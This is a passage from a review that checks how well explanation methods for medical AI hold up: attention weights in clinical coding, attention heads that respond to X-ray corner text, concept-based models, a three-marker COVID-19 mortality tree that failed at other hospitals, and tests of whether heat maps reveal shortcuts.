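| Attention weights | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 42.2 ± 3.7 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 32.0 ± 1.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 32.2 ± 1.7 |
| DeepLift | 31.2 ± 1.5 | 31.3 ± 1.2 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 43.0 ± 1.9 |

Attention weights matched the human-marked evidence better than the gradient methods did, but varied more from run to run. They often highlighted punctuation and other fragments without letters or digits. Such fragments made up 32.2% of the text but 5.8% of the marked evidence, and the runs that highlighted them most had the worst explanations. Edin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information about the surrounding text at these positions and retrieves it in the last layer. Training doesn't favour any particular storage position, so the position can change from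 run to run. On this account, a high weight on a comma correctly shows where the last layer got its information, but not which words that information came from.

The researchers' own method, AttInGrad, multiplies each word's attention weight by its gradient score, so a word must score high on both to stand out. It was also more faithful than attention alone when they removed the highlighted words, or kept only those words, and measured the effect on the prediction. They still needed records with the evidence already marked to choose the cutoff for highlighting a word.

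Training on marked evidence improved the attention weights but hardly changed the results of the gradient methods (last column of the table). If the network had started to rely on more sensible words, all the methods should have improved. Edin and colleagues conclude that the training probably corrected the attention weights and not the network's underlying logic. An explanation can therefore become more convincing to a human coder even though the model makes its predictions in much the same way as before.

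Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, tested three attention-based coding networks on newer MIMIC records as well. When they gave the best network only the 200 words with the highest attention weights, 11% to 16% of the text, its precision fell by 10% on the 50 most common codes and by 25% on the full set. Those words were therefore close to sufficient for many predictions, but they were not necessary. Removing them harmed this network less than the other two, apparently because it could use the same information elsewhere in the notes.

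Li and colleagues also had medical professionals mark the evidence in 150 summaries. The overlap with the networks' 200 highlighted words was at most 5.0%. The professionals marked only about 13 words per code, so 200 highlighted words could not have scored much above 12% even if they had included every one. On common codes, with 50 highlighted words, the best network still scored only 8.1%, while passages chosen by the language model Gemini 2-Flash scored 29.4%. However, Gemini was asked to find support for a given code and had no access to the coding network, so its passages may help a human coder check a code but cannot show why the network suggested it.

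### Attention maps for scans

Transformers that process images also have attention weights, and developers have presented these as a built-in alternative to Grad-CAM. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged that the attention maps highlighted the right slice in 136 of 150 scans and the core of the lesion in 57. Grad-CAM maps of a different network highlighted the right slice in 37 scans and the core of the lesion in none. The two networks may have relied on different parts of the scans, so the comparison does not show which method is more faithful.

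Other results are less favourable. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) compared attention maps with other methods on images of bowel polyps, breast tumours, inflamed oesophagus and broken bones, and found that the attention maps' usefulness depended on the task. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that Grad-CAM gave more precise maps than a method based on attention weights.

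### Heads that respond to the corner of an X-ray

Each layer of a transformer has several components called heads, each of which calculates its own set of attention weights. If a single head were responsible for a shortcut, researchers might be able to find it and switch it off. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) reports heads that respond to the text printed in the corners of chest X-rays.

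They examined all 144 heads of ViT-Base, a common image transformer, using 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection. On the first X-ray they examined, one head put 34.6% of its weight on a single patch, which contained printed text, while no other head put more than 12.4% on one patch. For every image, they divided the outlier head's average weight in the top left corner by its average weight in the centre, where the lungs are, and called the result spurious if the ratio was above 2. The ratio was above 2 for 123 images (62%).

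Muhumuza and Kalenzi stress that the average ratio was 57.5 in the spurious images and 0.77 in the others, with a tiny p-value. But they had used the ratio to divide the images into these groups, so a difference was guaranteed. Their editing experiment is better evidence. Covering the corner with a grey square did not work, because the head attended to the square. When they instead filled the corner with texture resembling the surrounding tissue, the weight on the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. The weight on the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 in the spurious images and stayed about the same in the others (0.99).

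This shows that the head attends to something in the corner, but not that text is required. The edit removed everything in the corner, and the corner's contrast was the best predictor of a high ratio. The paper calls the head both an annotation reader and a "corner-contrast detector", and the second description fits the evidence better.

The researchers repeated the measurement on X-rays from the NIH collection and on two other transformers, where they looked for the most suspicious head in the same way.

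| Transformer | X-rays | Images with a ratio above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | COVID-19 collection | 62% |
| ViT-Base | NIH | 79% |
| DeiT-Base | COVID-19 collection | 88% |
| ViT-Large | COVID-19 collection | 80% |

These checks, all by the same two researchers, supported the claim that these transformers contain heads that focus on the corners of X-rays, but they don't show that the heads implement a shortcut. The ViT-Base in the main experiment had been trained only on everyday photographs, so the head could not have learned that corner text predicts a disease. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that training on X-rays preserves the behaviour and may reinforce it. When they trained the whole network further, on 200 images, the share of spurious images rose from 61.5% to 62.5%, a difference of two images, while the average ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2. The behaviour persisted, but there is little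 sign that it grew stronger.

To find out whether the head affects diagnoses, they switched it off in two transformers that other developers had trained to diagnose chest X-rays. In the first, the diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the spurious images and 5.2% of the others (p = 0.340). In the second, it changed in only one of the 200 images (p = 0.435). Switching off the head and two more in the first transformer changed 9.8% of the diagnoses in spurious images and 11.7% in the others (p = 0.532). If the transformers had been using these heads to exploit corner text, switching them off should have changed more diagnoses in the spurious images than in the others.

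Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue instead that the network stores the corner information in many places, so removing a few heads leaves it intact, and that testing a model's outputs would miss the danger. Networks do often store information redundantly, but we would expect the same result if the heads had no influence on the diagnosis, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Adding the other two heads does not resolve this, because the researchers picked them for their concentrated weights and give no evidence that they respond to corners. They also do not report checking that the main head still responded to corners in the two classifiers.

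The study therefore does not show that these heads change the diagnosis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi measured only how editing the images changed the attention weights. They could use the same images for a more direct test by giving a diagnostic classifier each X-ray with and without the corner text and comparing its answers, much as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on COVID-19 X-rays. This would reveal an effect of the text even if the information were spread over many heads.

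## Do concept explanations and readable models hold up better?

Heat maps and attention weights show where a network's evidence may lie, but people still have to guess what the network detected there. Concept attribution reduces the guesswork by naming clinical signs, and a readable model needs no separate explanation. Researchers have retested both approaches, most thoroughly with a small decision tree that used three blood tests to predict deaths from COVID-19.

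### Scores for clinical concepts

Kim and colleagues call their method of concept attribution TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. If f(x) is the network's internal activity for an image x, v is the direction that separates images of the concept from random ones, hₖ turns the activity into a score for disease grade k, and X is the set of images with that grade, the concept's score is

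$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X : \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v > 0\}\big|}{|X|}$$

The formula measures how often a step towards the concept raises the network's score, but not by how much. A concept that raises every score by a trivial amount gets a 1, the same as a concept that decides every case.

Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on a network that grades diabetic eye disease. For the most severe grade, the scores were high for the signs doctors use to diagnose it. For mild disease, where microaneurysms are the deciding sign, the network also responded to a sign doctors associate with the next grade up. It often graded mild cases as moderate, as one would expect if it relied on that sign. This agreement is encouraging, but testing the claim would require removing the sign from the images and having the network grade them again. Nobody seems to have published such a test for this network,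 so the claim was *never retested*.

A concept's score also depends on the images chosen to illustrate it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, explained the same networks with different collections of labelled images and got different explanations. Many of the concepts were also harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. The study used everyday images, but the problem could easily arise in medicine. If the examples of bleeding came from one camera and the random images from another, the direction v would partly separate images by camera.

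Concept bottleneck models build the concepts into the network instead. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe a first stage g that predicts a list of concepts c from the image, and a second stage f that predicts the diagnosis from the list alone:

$$c = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(c)$$

For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the output is the severity of arthritis. A doctor who disagrees with a concept can correct it and see how the output changes. The explanation seems faithful by construction, because the second stage receives only the concepts.

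The first stage usually passes on scores instead of yes-or-no answers, and those scores can carry information beyond the concept itself. Suppose it gives bone spurs a score of 0.91 in severe arthritis and 0.87 in mild arthritis. A doctor would read both as spurs being present, but the second stage can use the difference to tell severe cases from mild ones, whatever feature of the image produced it. Researchers call this leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They chose concepts that should have been useless for the task, and the second stage still did better than chance.

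Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that training the two stages together encourages leakage, because the training loss then rewards concept scores that carry extra information about the label. Their heat maps for individual concepts often failed to highlight the part of the image that the concept describes. This is weak evidence, since heat maps have done poorly in other tests, but the digit experiment does not depend on it. The general claim that a bottleneck's output depends only on the named concepts is *contradicted*. Developers can check a particular medical model by replacing its concept scores with yes-or-no answers and measuring how much accuracy drops, although some of the drop would come from discarding genuine uncertainty about the concepts.

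TCAV and bottleneck models need someone to choose the concepts in advance. Researchers can instead look for concepts in the network's own activity with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites one layer's activity as a combination of a few units from a large set. They hope that each unit has one recognisable meaning. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to chest X-rays and inferred each unit's meaning from radiologists' reports on the images that activated it most. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) compared units from a mammogram model with the regions that experts had marked.

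In both cases, a unit's meaning comes from matching it to what experts see, so the meaning is plausible but not necessarily faithful. A unit that is active when the report mentions a pacemaker could be responding to the device, its wires or an enlarged heart. Editing the images would help tell these apart, and retraining the autoencoder would show whether the same units reappear.

### The asthma rule

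A readable model can still learn a misleading pattern, such as the lower risk for asthmatic patients in the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues described. The researchers found the pattern in a program that learns simple rules, and suspected that a neural network trained on the same patients had learned it too.

In 2015 they returned to the problem with an additive model, which calculates a risk score as

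$$\beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

plus some terms for pairs of features. Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at, showing how the risk changes with one feature. This model also treated asthma as protective. Two kinds of readable model therefore found the same pattern, which suggests that it comes from the patient records and not from an accident of training.

Doctors who knew the hospitals' practice believed that intensive treatment explained the pattern. If so, the pattern should weaken or disappear where asthmatic patients with pneumonia get ordinary care. Nobody seems to have published that comparison, so the claim that the pattern extends beyond the original records has not been retested.

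Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. They are less likely to notice a fault in a rule that agrees with medical knowledge.

### Three blood tests for COVID-19

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, used blood samples from 485 patients in the Wuhan region of China. Their software selected three markers. Lactic dehydrogenase (LDH) is an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood, C-reactive protein (CRP) rises with inflammation, and lymphocytes are a type of white blood cell. The decision tree has three steps:

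1. If LDH is above 365 units per litre, predict death.
2. Otherwise, if CRP is below 41.2 milligrams per litre, predict survival.
3. Otherwise, predict survival if lymphocytes make up more than 14.7% of white blood cells, and death if they do not.

Yan and colleagues reported that the three markers could predict deaths more than 10 days ahead with over 90% accuracy, and suggested that hospitals use the rule to decide which patients to treat first. They ranked LDH as the most important marker and noted that this fits medical knowledge, since high LDH levels accompany tissue breakdown in pneumonia and other diseases.

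The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because only 13 of the 110 test patients died and predicting survival for everyone would have been right 88% of the time. *Challenges in the application of a mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (Makhija, Bhatia and colleagues, 2021) gives the tree's original results as 100% for survival and 81% for death. No whole number of patients out of 13 comes to 81%, so this figure is probably the tree's precision, the share of its predicted deaths that were correct (13 of 16).

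Yan and colleagues trained the final tree only once, on a random 70% of 351 patients with complete measurements. A later re-analysis of their published data repeated the training 1,000 times with different random splits and tested every tree on the same 110 patients. Precision for deaths ranged from 0.52 to 0.81, with a mean of 0.70. The published tree's precision matched the highest of the 1,000. The trees correctly predicted between 8 and 13 of the 13 deaths (0.62 to 1). Even on the day before the outcome, some trees missed a third of the deaths. Predictions of survival varied much less.

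The test set included only 13 deaths, too few to establish how well any of these trees worked, because each death changes the share caught by almost eight percentage points. The check also used the same three markers in every tree, and on average the trees still caught 86% of the deaths. Within the Wuhan data, the markers still predicted death after retraining, but the reported performance was optimistic. The claim as a whole *held in part*.

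### The same tree in other hospitals

Other teams then applied the published tree to their own patients. Ferreira (2022), in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, cites three such studies (Barish et al., Quanjel et al. and Dupuis et al.) as evidence that the tree works poorly outside Wuhan. Chatterjee, Wilmink et al. (2022) reused the public data from Quanjel's Dutch patients and Dupuis's French intensive-care patients, along with the Wuhan data, in *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19*.

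*Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues, 2021) tested the tree in Chicago. *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020) tested it in London, and Makhija and colleagues tested it on patients from two hospitals in Delhi. The table lists the results from best to worst.

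| Patients | Deaths | Median LDH (units per litre) | AUROC of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan (Chatterjee and colleagues) | 154 of 344 | 558 in those who died, 251 in survivors | 0.868 |
| Delhi (Makhija and colleagues) | 25 of 120 | 288 overall | 0.77 |
| Chicago (Galanter and colleagues) | 21 of 207 | 297 overall | 0.69 |
| Netherlands (Chatterjee and colleagues) | 61 of 305 | 443 in those who died, 314 in survivors | 0.633 |
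| London (Gupta and colleagues) | 115 of 411 | 395 overall | 0.58 |
| French intensive care (Chatterjee and colleagues) | 42 of 116 | 493 in those who died, 389 in survivors | 0.552 |

Makhija and colleagues do not give an AUROC, but for a yes-or-no rule it equals the average of the share of deaths caught (88% in Delhi) and the share of survivors correctly identified (65%). The Chicago score comes from the 145 patients with the necessary measurements. In London, only 183 of the 411 patients had an LDH result, and Gupta and colleagues estimated the missing values statistically. The London score is therefore less certain than one based on 411 complete records would be, and its margin of error includes 0.5, the score for guessing.

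The claim that the published tree predicts deaths well in other hospitals is *contradicted*. Even in Delhi, which had the best of the five results from outside Wuhan, the tree predicted 55 deaths among 120 patients, and only 22 of those 55 died. Its precision was 40%, about half the original figure, even though deaths were more common in Delhi than in the original test set.

Most of the false alarms in Delhi involved severely ill patients who recovered. The tree correctly predicted survival for 21 of the 23 survivors with mild disease and 31 of 42 with moderate disease, but only 10 of 30 with severe disease. It would have been little help to a hospital deciding which severely ill patients most needed an intensive-care bed.

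In a follow-up by the same group, *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients*, Bhatia, Makhija and colleagues (2022) repeat the 65% figure but describe it as the accuracy for predicting severity, whereas in the original study it was the accuracy for predicting survival.

### Why the cut-off did not travel

The LDH levels in the table suggest that the tree failed because many survivors outside Wuhan were above its cut-off of 365. In Wuhan, at least three-quarters of the survivors had an LDH of 312 or less. In the French intensive-care units, more than half of the survivors were above 365, so the tree wrongly predicted their deaths at the first step. In London, the median for all patients with a result was 395, though only 28% of the patients died.

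Galanter and colleagues give the same explanation for Chicago, where the mean LDH was 386. A few very high values pulled the mean up, so it exaggerates the problem. The median was 297, and a quarter of patients were above 417, so between a quarter and a half of patients exceeded the cut-off. That is still far more than the 10% who died.

Laboratories also use two kinds of kit to measure LDH, which give different numbers for the same blood. The normal range is 240 to 480 with the kit used in Delhi, and 135 to 250 with the one that Makhija and colleagues think Yan's team used. A result of 365 is normal on the first scale but almost one and a half times the upper limit on the second. Makhija and colleagues converted their results before applying the tree. A hospital that used the published rule without converting its results could have predicted death for patients with normal LDH.

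They also suggest that genetic differences between populations may matter, because a gene variant linked to LDH levels is much more common in Europeans than in East Asians. This is speculative, since they did not compare the patients' genes with their LDH levels. Galanter and colleagues cite a study of healthy people in Hawaii that found at most minor differences in LDH between ethnic groups. Differences in how ill patients were when they reached hospital could also account for much of the variation.

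The timing of the blood test is another likely cause. Yan's team used each patient's final sample, taken close to death or discharge, but a hospital deciding whom to treat first has only the early samples. In Ferreira's re-analysis of the Wuhan data, no patient with an LDH below 261 in the final sample died, while 9% of those with an LDH below 328 in the first sample after admission did.

A much larger study from Japan, *Serum Lactate Dehydrogenase Level One Week after Admission Is the Strongest Predictor* (Nakakubo, Unoki and colleagues, 2023), supports this. It analysed 8,860 hospital patients, of whom 475 died. LDH alone, measured about a week after admission, predicted death with an AUROC of 0.88. The best set of admission tests they found to combine with age, sex, weight and other illnesses did not include LDH. Among patients whose LDH was high at admission, 9.4% died if it was still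 high a week later, compared with 0.7% if it had returned to normal.

The tree also does not use age, so it applies the same LDH cut-off of 365 to younger and older patients. Ferreira split the Wuhan patients at age 62 and then divided each group at its median LDH, which was 232.5 in the younger group and 470 in the older one. Among patients below their group's median, none of the younger ones died, but 60% of the older ones did.

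### The marker and the rule

Although the tree failed, Yan and colleagues' claim that high LDH accompanies death from COVID-19 held up. Patients who died had higher LDH than survivors in the Wuhan, Dutch and French data, and in an Italian dataset that Chatterjee and colleagues examined. The other two markers, CRP and lymphocyte levels, did not differ significantly between patients who died and those who survived in the French intensive-care units.

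Other models that used LDH also transferred better than the tree. In Chicago, Galanter and colleagues tested eight models developed in China. The best was a regression formula, which adds up weighted measurements to give a risk. It combined LDH, CRP and age, and had an AUROC of 0.89. Two other formulas that included LDH scored 0.84, one predicting death and the other predicting death or admission to intensive care. The tree scored 0.69, though it also used LDH and CRP.

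One reason may be that a formula raises the predicted risk gradually, while the tree's prediction changes sharply between an LDH of 364 and 366. The choice of score also favours the formulas. If LDH rises equally in every patient, their ranking by LDH stays the same, but more of them cross the tree's fixed cut-off. The formulas have a similar weakness when a hospital needs a probability. Gupta and colleagues found that every COVID-19 model that gave probabilities matched the real death rates poorly in London.

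The benefit of adding LDH to simpler information is also uncertain. All three successful formulas in Chicago included age. One, which uses age, LDH, lymphocytes and blood oxygen, scored 0.76 in London, the same as age alone. None of the 22 models Gupta and colleagues tested was consistently more useful than the best single measurement, which was age for predicting deaths and blood oxygen for predicting deterioration. In Japan, however, adding the one-week LDH result to age, sex, weight and other illnesses raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.93. The claim that LDH improves predictions *held in part*, and the improvement depends on when doctors measure LDH.

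Two smaller studies retrained models on the markers, with different results. Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients*, developed a model in Wuhan using LDH, CRP, lymphocytes and two other blood measurements. It had an AUROC of 0.85 among 81 patients in Würzburg, Germany. They also reported more than 90% accuracy there, but only nine of the patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been 89% accurate.

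*Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* (Masvekar, Kosa and colleagues, 2022) reported less success in Italy with a model that combined the three markers with age and sex. Its AUROC was 0.91 in the 30 patients used for training, but 0.60 in a third group of critically ill patients, of whom only 62 had all the measurements. Age and sex alone scored 0.57 in that group. As in the French units, nearly everyone was old or very ill, which leaves less for any marker to distinguish. The result is a reason not to use the markers for such patients, but it is weak evidence of how they work in people who have just arrived at hospital.

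### What readability contributed

Readability did help the retesters. Anyone could apply the tree from its three cut-offs, and anyone who knew the local LDH levels could see why it predicted too many deaths. Many other models were harder to test. Of the 41 papers Galanter and colleagues considered, only eight described a model in enough detail to test and used measurements available for enough patients. But developers can also make a model testable by publishing the necessary numbers or an online calculator, as they did for seven of those eight models, all of them regression formulas.

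Even so, the tree itself did not show that 365 was a poor cut-off for other hospitals. A doctor could read all three steps, agree that each made medical sense, and still have no way to know how much they depended on the kit, the timing of the sample or the mix of patients. A simple model can also be harder to use than it looks. Only 120 of the 841 patients in Delhi had all three measurements, and Makhija and colleagues point out that hospitals with few resources, which might benefit most from such a rule, often lack the tests it needs.

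The tree was also one of many that might have fitted the Wuhan data. Ferreira found 53 variables in those data significantly associated with death. Chatterjee and colleagues' model based only on age scored 0.833 on the Wuhan patients, not significantly worse than the tree's 0.868. The software's selection of the three markers therefore doesn't show that they are uniquely important. Any readable model has this problem when many different models fit the data about equally well (a large Rashomon set).

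### A network wired like a cell

Some researchers try to combine the flexibility of a neural network with named parts. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced one such network, P-NET, in *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Network for Prostate Cancer Discovery*. It uses genetic changes in a tumour to predict whether a prostate cancer is at an early stage or has spread and become resistant to treatment. Its units stand for genes, the biological pathways those genes take part in, and broader processes that include the pathways. Two units are connected only if a database of known biology links them.

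This makes P-NET easier to interpret than an ordinary network, but it isn't a readable model, since nobody can follow all its weights. Elmarakeby and colleagues used DeepLift to rank the units by importance. They followed up one highly ranked gene, MDM4, in the laboratory and found that prostate cancer cells with extra MDM4 were better at surviving a drug that blocks male hormones. The experiment supports a claim about the disease, but it doesn't test whether P-NET's predictions rely on MDM4. Similarly, LDH can be a good marker without the COVID-19 tree being a good rule.

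In *Reliable Interpretability of Biology-Inspired Deep Neural Networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) trained P-NET repeatedly from different random starts and found that the importance of individual units varied between runs. As with the brain scans, a ranking of units from a single run is therefore weak evidence about the disease.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny also found a bias that averaging over many runs would not remove. The wiring gives some units many more connections than others, partly because biologists have studied some genes and pathways more than others. When they trained networks on artificial data in which no gene was more informative than the rest, some units still scored as important because of their position in the network. They recommend training the network many times and comparing each unit's importance with its importance in the artificial data, so that a well-studied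 pathway does not rank highly merely because it has many connections. The claim that P-NET's rankings identify the biology behind advanced prostate cancer *held in part*, with the laboratory results for MDM4 as its strongest support.

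## Can explanations reveal wrong decisions and unknown faults?

Hospitals and auditors could use explanations for three purposes. They might suspect that a network relies on a shortcut, such as a tag in the corner of an X-ray, and want to confirm it. They might suspect nothing and hope the explanations reveal a fault. Or they might want a warning that the prediction for a particular patient is wrong. A method that is good at confirming suspected shortcuts can still miss unsuspected faults and wrong predictions for individual patients.

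*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test images often contain the same shortcuts as the training images. Test scores therefore rarely reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected. Sourget and colleagues add that methods for detecting bias often look for a single type of bias and need someone to know about it in advance.

### Shortcuts that researchers planted

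Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in training images so they would know what a good explanation should reveal. They used hand X-rays, which show how mature a child's bones are, as well as knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one version of the hand X-rays, they added the hospital tag "MGH" to images of children who had not reached puberty. Other versions had a striped pattern or a blurred background.

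To check that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added it to images the network had placed in other classes. They called a network faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the shortcut, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for every class and every shortcut. The table shows the structural similarity of the heat maps for the tag in hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

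| Maps compared | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, and only somewhat less when the network ignored it. Clark and colleagues later found the same with watermarks. An auditor who suspects that a network relies on the tag therefore learns little from seeing it highlighted, unless a sound network is available for comparison.

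The last row represents an auditor who does not know about the tag and looks at images without it. For Guided Backpropagation, the faulty network's maps look much like the sound network's, so nothing would seem wrong. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb. Those maps did change, but an auditor would struggle to interpret the change because two sound networks can also produce different maps, as the retrained brain-scan networks did. With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the researchers looked for the blur.

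TCAV scores only the concepts its users choose. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them as concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It did not detect the blur. When the researchers compared only the scores for ordinary clinical concepts, they found no significant difference between faulty and sound networks.

### Users who did not know what to look for

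Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a model before. The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
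|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who saw TCAV scores and knew about possible shortcuts leaned towards rejecting the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had not been warned. However, without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty classifier a median rating one point below the sound one, while people without explanations gave both a median of 4. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, though a rating of 3 would probably not stop anyone from using the classifier.

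Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticised the similarity scores. In their version of the test, maps of pure noise scored above 0.96, close to the score of an ideal explanation. They proposed replacing the human judge with a trained classifier. For each of three planted shortcuts, they trained 100 faulty networks and 100 sound ones on computer-generated shapes. The classifier then predicted from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it.

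Given heat maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of images and at least 98% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. It succeeded even on images that did not contain the shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class, although a person could see no obvious sign of the fault in those maps. So explanations can contain information about a shortcut that people fail to notice. But the classifier had learned from 70 faulty networks with the same shortcut, and an auditor facing an unsuspected fault has no such collection.

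The experiment therefore doesn't answer the question about human users. Nobody seems to have repeated the user study with doctors and medical images, the setting that matters most here, to check the claim that people cannot find unsuspected shortcuts with these explanations.

### When explanations did reveal the shortcut

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, had more success with chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart, adding a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area to between 0% and 100% of the images with the condition and to none of the healthy images. The test images had the same artefacts in the same proportions, so the networks' scores rose as the shortcut became more reliable.

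They measured how much of the artefact lay within the hottest 10% of each map, and how much the map changed when they removed the artefact. SHAP did extremely well with the tag but poorly with the lines. It scored whole patches of the image, and a small tag fits into a patch more easily than a long, thin line. Guided Backpropagation gave the artefact about the same prominence whether or not the network relied on it.

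Attri-Net, a network designed to be interpretable, performed best overall. It draws a map for each disease, then uses a simple formula to make its prediction from the maps. It was the only method that highlighted the bright lines in a way people could easily interpret. Sun and colleagues take this as support for Rudin's case for interpretable models. Their conclusion is reasonable for these artefacts, but it is based on a single interpretable model.

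The study is better evidence about whether heat maps can confirm a suspected shortcut than about whether they can reveal an unknown one. Sun and colleagues knew where the artefact was and scored each map on that area. They also used only images in which adding the artefact changed the network's answer. That selection is itself an intervention test, and it shows that the artefact matters without a heat map. They did not test whether people would notice the fault, though they call such experiments the ultimate assessment.

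A follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), comes closer to revealing an unknown fault. Attri-Net can also produce one overall picture for each disease. After it was trained on images that the researchers had contaminated with the tag "CXR-ROOM1", its picture for an enlarged heart contained that text in legible form. Someone who had never suspected a tag could have read it. A blurred background or an unusual scanner setting would be much harder to recognise.

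Explanations can also reveal shortcuts that nobody planted. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) used a tool called BEE to search for phrases that a classifier of chest X-ray notes associated with each label. BEE linked "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" to notes that reported no disease. The researchers then added "chest examination" to every note, which should not have changed any diagnosis. The classifier's recall rose by 2.1% for notes without findings and fell by 2.2% for notes with them. The claim that the phrase affects the output *held up* in this test, although the effect is small. Suspicious phrases in a text are also easier to list than suspicious features in an image, because a phrase already has a name.

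### Correcting the heat map

If an auditor finds that a network's saliency maps highlight the wrong part of an image, retraining the network until they highlight the right part may not fix the fault. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) reported this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, although they had expected the retraining to work.

One task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from PadChest and the NIH. In the training data, 90% of the patients with the condition came from PadChest, and in the test data 90% came from the NIH. An ordinary network scored an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 when the disease was unrelated to the hospital. In the other task, pneumonia was correlated with the direction of the X-ray beam, and the researchers reversed the correlation for testing. The ordinary network scored 0.20, far worse than guessing, because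 it relied on the beam direction, which now indicated the wrong answer.

The researchers then tried to keep the networks from using anything outside a chosen region. For the heart task, the region was a circle that left out the edges of the image, and for pneumonia it was the boxes that experts had drawn around the disease. The table shows three of the five methods they tried. "Overlap" is the area shared by the region and the hottest part of a gradient map, divided by the total area the two cover.

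| Training method | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scramble everything outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Penalise features that change when the outside is scrambled | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalise heat outside the region | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

For pneumonia, penalising heat outside the boxes produced the best maps, but the network trained this way did no better than guessing. The network with the highest score had slightly worse maps than the ordinary network. In the heart task, two methods improved both the maps and the scores, so the maps were somewhat informative. But a score of 0.74 is well below 0.93, which suggests that networks with much better maps were still relying on the hospital.

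A shortcut inside the chosen region could explain this. The direction of the X-ray beam changes how the whole chest looks, including the lungs, so moving the map's highlights to the lungs does not remove the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues also tested artificial images with a marker in one corner, and on those the maps and scores did improve together. Correcting the map seems to work when the shortcut lies outside the chosen region.

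The claim that a network will generalise if its heat map highlights the right region is *contradicted*, at least as a general rule. Viviano and colleagues warn that their datasets were small and the differences between training and test data were extreme, so the link between correct heat maps and generalisation might be stronger in ordinary use. Still, a developer who has corrected a map should test the network on images where the shortcut is absent or reversed. Attri-Net needs the same test. After guided retraining, the planted text disappeared from its overall picture, and the researchers took this as a sign that the network depended on the text less.

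### Warning of a wrong prediction at a new hospital

A heat map would help a doctor with a single patient if it looked different when the prediction was wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this on a large scale in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*

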